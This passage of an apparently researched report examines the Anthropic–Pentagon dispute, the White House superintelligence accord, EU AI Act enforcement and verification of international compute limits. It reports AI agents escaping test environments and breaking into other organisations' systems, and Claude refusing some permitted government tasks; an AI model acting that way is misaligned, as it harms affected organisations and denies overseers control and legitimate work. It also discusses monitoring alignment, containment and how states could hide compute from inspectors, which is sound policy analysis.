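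At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the defence department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, pointed out to government contractors that both men made their announcements on social media without citing any legal authority.

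Federal agencies quickly obeyed the president. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models immediately, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury removed it within a week. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it, and a State Department official told colleagues to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS", meaning on the president's orders. Lin later held that most of the agencies had acted unlawfully.

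Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its agreement with the department. Because it refused publicly, it could not have escaped notice. If it had considered only these sums, it would have accepted the clause. It may have expected the courts to reduce the penalty, or valued its reputation among customers and employees, but conviction probably mattered too.

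Hegseth had demanded a contract term, which suppliers have no general duty to accept, so Anthropic did not defy a legal order by refusing. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said on 5 March that Anthropic would challenge the designation in court and supply Claude at nominal cost while the department changed suppliers. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so Anthropic never had to decide whether to obey a direct command.

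### Two statutes and two rulings

The department used two statutes to designate Anthropic in early March, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
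| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
| Main ground | The government retaliated against speech and misused the statute | The department reasonably feared that Claude would not perform tasks it needed |

Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing military procurement during an active conflict.

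In her August ruling, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same actions without the speech. It argued that it had acted only after Anthropic refused its terms, and that it would have seen the same risk if the company had said nothing in public.

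Lin was not convinced, because the department had worked under both restrictions for two years. No official had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. In his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after writing it, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin also noted that officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking ability, which made it hard to believe they considered the company a saboteur.

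Lin also held that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting. Anthropic could have corrected a serious mistake in Michael's warning that it might disable or alter Claude during a war. Once a model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. The government eventually stopped defending Michael's claim. It also conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, which is very different from arguing openly over contract terms.

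The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a broader statute. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority read "manipulate" in § 4713 to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which requires no bad intention. In an opinion quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble. But he thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and allowed by contract.

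This concern applies even without a back door, because training shapes what a model will do before anyone installs it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary favourable to the Pentagon, notes that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and intercepted material describing violence. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem with the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix it. A supplier's caution can therefore deprive an agency of something it needs, even when the supplier means no harm.

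Anthropic argues that the appeals court majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as grounds for a blacklist, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Every major developer controls its models partly by training them to refuse some requests. If the majority is right, the government can treat this ordinary practice as a security risk.

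The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute, but the two courts disagreed about motive. The D.C. majority thought the department excluded Anthropic for rejecting its terms, while Lin thought the government had punished it for criticising them publicly. Scientific American reported that, before the break, a senior official told Axios the government would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand", a remark that fits either explanation.

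The Pentagon can now keep Claude off its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The D.C. ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude, and Lin's ruling against the wider measures appears to remain in force. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

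### What rivals agreed to

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon became public on the same day as Trump's ban. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that OpenAI and xAI both accepted the Pentagon's demands. The Pentagon argued that existing law and military policy already covered Anthropic's concerns, so a company lost nothing by accepting "all lawful uses". OpenAI's arrangement reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked internal post and later apologised for its tone. xAI's agreement put its Grok model on classified systems despite government concerns about its security, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.

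Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that he had many other suppliers, none of whom had raised such concerns. Anthropic's refusal had much less effect because competitors accepted the department's clause. The department had to replace a model that Hegseth himself said had "exquisite capabilities", but it gave the work to those competitors.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Retired senior officers and 149 former judges also filed briefs, as did a group that included Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI. The briefs did not change what Anthropic's competitors had agreed to.

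If every frontier developer had refused together, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to get what it wanted. But a handful of companies, run by people voters could not remove, would then have been deciding what an elected government's armed forces could do. A company's refusal to sell is easiest to defend when the buyer has alternatives, which is also when it achieves the least. The problem would be worse if one company were far ahead in developing superintelligence. Its refusal would amount to a veto, and a government that forced it to comply would gain a capability that no other supplier could match.

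### Who was entitled to decide

The Pentagon's argument rests on democratic authority. Voters chose the president, the Senate confirmed Hegseth, and Congress writes the laws that the armed forces must follow. If suppliers could impose moral conditions, military policy would depend partly on private contracts that voters cannot change. Another supplier's conditions might be much worse than Anthropic's. For instance, an executive who disliked an ally could forbid the army from using his software to defend it. Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions, and says his two exceptions concern broad categories of use, not particular operations.

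A private company can ordinarily choose what to sell. Drug companies, for example, have refused to supply their products for executions without claiming any authority over prisons. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was equally free to choose another supplier. In her view, the government broke the law by going much further and punishing Anthropic across the whole economy.

Anthropic has a stronger claim to decide how its model is used in weapons than in surveillance. A developer knows a good deal about how its model fails, so it can say that the model is too unreliable for a weapon without claiming authority over the military. It has no comparable expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow. When Anthropic refused to allow a form of surveillance that may be legal, it substituted its judgement for that of Congress.

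But Congress may never have considered what AI can do with records that the government is allowed to buy. Until it does, "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the executive branch, which would conduct the surveillance.

Each side could say it was defending human control. Hegseth wanted the technology to be directed by officials who answer to voters. Amodei wanted a person to remain involved before a weapon killed someone, and to prevent surveillance that could make citizens less able to hold those officials to account. Even if the developer and the machine obeyed a defence secretary perfectly, the public would have little control over the machine if it had lost its influence over the secretary.

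Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and Ball has argued that depending on such people limits what rulers can do. An autonomous weapon that reliably obeyed its commander would satisfy the demand that AI systems follow human orders, but it would remove that limit.

The dispute also shows that human institutions can conflict, so it isn't enough to say that developers should obey them. If Lin is right, the president and the defence secretary used their authority to punish a critic, and Anthropic needed a court to protect it from them. The government appealed against her provisional order without asking for an emergency stay, and Anthropic has continued to challenge the D.C. ruling in court. Both sides have so far treated judges as entitled to settle the legal question, even though the judges disagree.

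### Whether a group of governments could have settled it

In his September interview with CBS, Amodei suggested "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments, according to the transcript Obsolete published. This answers the objection that an unelected executive should not set the limits, and joint governance would also make it harder for one government to abuse its power. Whether it would have resolved the dispute with the Pentagon depends on how the governments made decisions together.

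If the United States had a veto, it could block any limit on its own forces, which would leave Anthropic in the same position as before. Without a veto, the United States would have to let foreign governments overrule it on military and domestic policy. The current administration, which rejects global regulation of AI, would be very unlikely to agree to that.

A joint rule on surveillance would be especially difficult. Anthropic's restriction protected Americans, and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work. Other democracies would probably want the same protection for their own citizens, but extending it would restrict intelligence work that Anthropic already permits. The rule might therefore satisfy neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic.

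A joint body might do better with weapons, because engineers can test reliability. Its members could agree on how often a system may misidentify a target and have independent experts measure the error rate. But the body might then approve a weapon that Anthropic still thought unsafe. Amodei said he could not accept the Pentagon's demand "in good conscience", and he has not said whether a vote by several governments would change that. If it would not, he is asking those governments mainly for advice rather than a binding decision.

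Joint governance would take years to create, which is too long for a dispute in which Hegseth gave Amodei three days. Congress could settle the immediate dispute without involving any foreign government. It could require a warrant before agencies use AI to combine purchased records about Americans, and a person's approval of each target that an AI-controlled weapon attacks. Those uses would then be unlawful without the warrant or approval, so Anthropic would have much less to object to in the Pentagon's clause. The same limits would apply when the Pentagon used models from OpenAI or xAI.

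## The voluntary White House accord and the binding European AI Act

A government can avoid fighting each developer over contract terms by collecting promises from all of them or passing a law. The Trump administration collected promises on 29 September 2026, when the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The European Union had already passed the AI Act, and eight weeks before the signing it gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on the largest models. Any signatory that sells its models in Europe is covered by both.

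### The four commitments

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out what each company undertook to have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
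- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone acts on them

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

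The accord's title is misleading because, on the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The accord therefore deals with today's frontier models, not only with systems far beyond human ability. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the order also called for a federal definition of the new term within 60 days.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. One company might let an auditor test its models for six months while another showed its auditor a week's worth of paperwork, and both could claim to have kept their word. Matt Schruers, who heads a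 technology trade group, made a related point about proposed laws at a debate in December, saying legislators first had to define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The board committee could stop a training run at Meta only with Zuckerberg's consent, because he controls a majority of the votes and can replace the directors. Such a committee could have more power at a company with dispersed shareholders, although OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that even full legal authority may not be enough.

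Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both companies had joined the Biden administration's similar scheme in 2023, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Microsoft now trains its own large models, so the accord leaves out at least one serious developer under American jurisdiction.

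### Oversight and the first deadlines

Trump first spoke of a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he instead announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group adopted a charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days after its creation, around 1 February 2027.

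Clayton talks as if he were running a regulator. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that Americans want to know that the government is requiring developers to address any harm, and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. He was responding partly to the discovery that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. The government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to keep it from happening again. Clayton is also considering mandatory incident reports, which would need a legal basis that the accord doesn't provide.

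On 3 December, officials met the six companies and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will monitor its models' alignment. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance.

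Before that meeting, the accord had no deadlines. The most visible step any signatory had taken under it was OpenAI's November agreement with four outside assessors, who got much less access than Altman had promised. The new deadlines make failure easier to see, because outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, even if they can't tell how good the auditor is.

### Duties under the AI Act

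The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other businesses build into their products. Providers, the companies that put these models on the European market, must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce risks to the public, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2026.

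A code of practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, explains how to meet the Act's duties. Providers do not have to sign it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

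Meta rejected the European code, though it still has to obey the Act. Fourteen months later, Zuckerberg was willing to sign the American accord. A regulator could hold Meta to the code's details, but nobody can hold it to the accord's. This suggests that a signature on the accord is weak evidence that the signer is willing to accept outside control.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from a provider, access and test its models, order it to reduce a risk, and fine it. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or have the model withdrawn, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A provider can be fined just for refusing to supply information or access.

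### Enforcement since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then. It now expected companies to have checked which rules applied to them, written the necessary documents and appointed a European representative. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

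In October the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies by the end of January, as Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

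Both companies replied, which is modest evidence that American developers obey a foreign regulator. But replying requires little of them, and by early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a market restriction under these rules.

Detection is likely to be the Commission's main problem. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (Yicai, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may help it learn of incidents sooner. But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) to cover every provider whose models may need testing.

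### The fine and the value of a lead

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any provider with a turnover above €500 million.

| Turnover in the previous year | Maximum fine | Equivalent in days of sales |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | 55 |
| €500 million | €15 million | 11 |
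| €20 billion | €600 million | 11 |
| €400 billion | €12 billion | 11 |

Suppose the company with €20 billion in turnover spends €15 billion a year on computing and staff. A fine of €600 million would add 4% to those costs. The company would notice the increase, but it might well think the breach worthwhile.

For instance, the company might skip a required safety test and release a model three months early. If the model brings in €4 billion a year, the company gains €1 billion in sales. If running the model costs half of that, the company keeps €500 million. In the inequality G > p × S, G is €500 million and S is at most €600 million. The fine therefore deters the company only if p, the chance that the Commission catches it and fines it in full, is above five in six, which a 36-person unit probably can't achieve.

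Fast growth weakens the deterrent further. If the company's turnover triples to €60 billion, a fine based on the previous year's €20 billion comes to only 1% of current sales. The deterrent is stronger for a company that earns €400 billion mainly from advertising, because a breach by its AI division could cost it €12 billion, which may be more than the division earns.

These examples involve ordinary commercial gains, but a lead in building superintelligence could be worth far more. If it secured even 1% of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic has talked of, it would be worth $300 billion, hundreds of times the €600 million fine. Legislators could raise the cap, and the Act already allows fines of up to 7% of turnover for banned practices such as selling apps that generate fake nude images of real people, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence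 pushback* (2026) reports. But a 7% fine would cost the company in the example only €1.4 billion.

Losing access to the European market may matter more than the fine. If Europe provides a fifth of the company's sales, exclusion costs it €4 billion a year. The lost sales exceed the maximum fine after 55 days and keep growing until the company complies. Its European customers would move to competitors, and some might not come back. Multinational firms that want the same model in every office might drop the company's model outside Europe too. A developer that funds its next training run from sales could not ignore these losses for long.

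The Commission would find the power hard to use. European businesses that had built products on the model would be hurt along with the developer, and the American government might retaliate. Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. A developer may also decide it can do without the European market for a while. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

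Large technology companies usually obey European decisions in the end. The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in an antitrust case in 2017. Google fought the fine until its appeal failed in 2024, but it changed how it displayed shopping results while the case went on. A seven-year dispute over a frontier model would outlast several generations of the technology, so the Commission would need to secure changes during the case, as it did with Google.

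### American states and the Federal Trade Commission

Some American states have passed binding rules while the federal government relies on promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to register with the state, and gives them 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident.

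The penalties are small. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in about every 26 minutes. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These laws probably work mainly through publicity and by giving courts and regulators a written standard for judging a company's conduct.

Three other state measures, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405, concern outside checks on AI developers and the people who do the checking. A register of qualified auditors would fill a gap in the White House accord. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, says his state is considering mandatory audits and how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

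The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge them in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed treating some state AI rules as overridden by federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these steps is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law on its own authority.

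Some states have retreated anyway. The White House told Utah's Senate leader in February that Fiefia's bill on frontier developers was "unfixable", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the technology industry had asked for a veto. So an institution without clear authority can still get some others to comply, at least when they fear being sued or losing money.

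Congress could settle the matter by passing a federal law that displaces, or pre-empts, state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. A year later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes.

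Democrats take control of both houses in January, which makes Trahan's version more likely to pass. Trump could still veto it, and none of the three speakers at the December debate expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

The FTC is also investigating several leading AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and will probably compel executives to testify and hand over documents. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is studying whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account.

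The inquiry could give the accord some indirect legal force. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers. If a company advertised an independent audit that it had never commissioned, the FTC could treat the claim as deception, even though it had no duty to commission one. This threat is weaker when the promise is vague, because a company that says it "will aim to" convene a committee and then doesn't has hardly deceived anyone. Ferguson would also have to be willing to act against companies whose self-policing the president has praised.

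### Training, internal use and sale

A developer could use superintelligence to design weapons or hack rivals without selling it, so a rule that applies only once customers get access could come too late.

The accord's signatories promised that, while training a model, they would monitor its abilities and alignment and keep it from entering other systems. But they did not agree to stop training at any level of ability or to ask anyone's permission before going further.

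The AI Act can be enforced, but it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during testing but would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the law applies to an unreleased model only after its developer has lost control of it. OpenAI or Anthropic could reasonably argue in court that an accident does not put a product on the market.

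The Commission has a stronger argument for models that a company does sell. The Act requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission might treat the summer's incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe would then have to consider containment while still training it.

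The AI Act constrains a developer much less if it never plans to sell its most powerful system. Musk's idea of withholding new capabilities from the public would keep those models largely outside the Act. California's SB 53 comes closer to regulating internal use. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but it doesn't give the state power to halt the work.

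Trahan's revised bill would go further by requiring disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It addresses how a company might build superintelligence more directly than the other American proposals do. An auditor who found AI systems designing their successors with almost no human supervision could tell the government before those successors existed, but someone would still need the authority to stop the work.

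Under the European AI Act, where a developer sells matters more than where it is based. A Chinese or American company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must appoint a representative there, keep the required documents, and, if the model has systemic risk, meet the same safety duties as a French company. A company that sells nothing in Europe and whose models have no effect there has no obligations under the Act. The White House accord covers only the companies that signed it, all of which are American. A laboratory in Beijing that trained a superintelligent system for its own government's use would therefore violate neither the Act nor the accord, and only an agreement between governments could bind it.

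## Whether rival states would accept limits and inspection

The United States and China would not keep an agreement to limit AI for long unless each could check that the other was complying. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an inspectorate for this purpose, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

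### From an inspectorate to a treaty

The agency in OpenAI's proposal would inspect AI systems, require audits, limit how widely developers could release their systems, and set security requirements. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make those parts compulsory. Developers might also agree to limit how much AI's abilities grow each year. The proposal gave no figure for the threshold and did not explain what would happen to a country that refused inspection.

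Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, answer both questions in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
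- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve a run before it starts.
- Further training of a model that existed before the treaty may not exceed 10²³.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train another model with that much computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposals with higher caps, one at 10²⁵, where the European AI Act's stricter duties begin, and two at 10²⁷. The proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand, which reflects how little anyone knows about where the danger starts. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because of that uncertainty.

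Each government would have to punish its own researchers and companies severely enough to deter banned work. If a state broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to cover deliberate attempts by researchers to build superintelligence.

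The United States and China would run the coalition through a council on which each had a veto. The veto makes it easier for both to join, but the council would also have to approve challenge inspections, which are visits to a site where one country suspects another of cheating. As the draft's article on governance stands, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres, and the other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites.

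### What inspectors could count

An inspectorate could track advanced AI chips more easily than most goods because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, that three firms make the memory they need, and that only ASML of the Netherlands makes the essential lithography machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues think it could accept chip inspections in a similar way.

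Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch had located data centres containing 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

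Heat and electricity use can reveal a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment normally used for a much bigger building. In one test, a program that searched for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones.

The table shows how quickly hidden clusters of different sizes could break a treaty, assuming each chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that rate.

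| Size in H100s | What an observer might see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A site that is very difficult to hide | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hotel | 4 weeks | 80 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |
| 16 | A few servers | 5 years | 5,000 years |

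Inspectors could enforce a cap of 10²⁷ operations fairly well, because a violator would need either an enormous site or a very long time. But that cap would allow training runs a thousand times larger than Scher and colleagues think prudent. To enforce their own cap of 10²⁴, inspectors would have to find equipment that looks like an ordinary shipping container. The limit on further training would be even harder to enforce, because 16 unmonitored chips could exceed 10²³ operations in six months.

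These sizes also assume that nobody is trying to hide their site. A government could put its cooling equipment underground or build next to a steelworks that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

### What inspectors could not easily see

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, below the level at which their proposed treaty requires any monitoring. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, but allow work on specific applications such as drug discovery.

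*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes monitoring researchers rather than algorithms, since an algorithm can fit in a notebook. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that might be doing banned research. The paper warns that publishing such methods could help people evade them.

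Watching researchers will reveal less as AI agents take over their work. A company can keep a complete log of what an agent did, which it can't do for a person, but foreign inspectors would have to persuade the company to share the log and then confirm that it was genuine.

A cap on training also doesn't restrict models that already exist. A company can get more out of one without another training run by giving it longer to reason or by running thousands of copies. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model is dangerous to use, governments would have to control its use too, which would require much more intrusive inspection. Small groups might also divide a training run among many sites, each below the size that inspectors look for.

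*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check what large numbers of chips are doing. Governments could start on three with little preparation: encouraging whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using their intelligence services. All three have been used in arms control, but they work only if someone talks or makes a mistake.

The other three methods need equipment. Chips could keep a secure record of their own activity, separate devices could intercept data passing between chips, or sensors could check whether a data centre's power use matches the work its owner declares. Some chips already have suitable security features, but engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested much of what the full system needs. Baker and colleagues expect that, until they do, a determined state could get around these methods.

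A defence ministry might object to inspection even if the equipment worked perfectly. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also endanger a country. An inspector who could see everything in an American data centre might help China copy a model or choose a target. Baker and colleagues therefore want devices that confirm what a developer has done without revealing its models, data or code.

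### How long a pause could last

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rivals would have reason to keep a verified pause. In his example, the follower starts six months behind. It progresses mostly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch up in secret. That gives the leader up to a year to notice and respond.

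The time the follower would need to catch up shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. If their computing power doubles every six months, that time falls to 5.7 months after two years. The less time the leader has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it needs to deter it. In the example, the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause from month 19, when the leader has less than 6.9 months to respond.

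The pause could last until about month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would have no reason to start one if it cost twice as much. These figures depend on assumptions about national interests that nobody can measure. Whatever the exact numbers, an agreement that freezes AI's abilities while the stock of chips grows becomes easier to break each month.

This is a problem for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at its most basic, an arms control deal between the United States and China. The two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. Semafor reported that people who favour faster AI development dismissed the fears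 behind the plan.

Even if monitoring cost half as much, a five-year pause would be nearly twice as long as Gan's example supports. Plan A partly addresses this by letting each side disable the other's newer computing capacity if the agreement collapses. For instance, each country might build data centres in third countries, where its rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. But governments that will not yet let foreigners inspect their data centres are unlikely to give them the means to disable those data centres.

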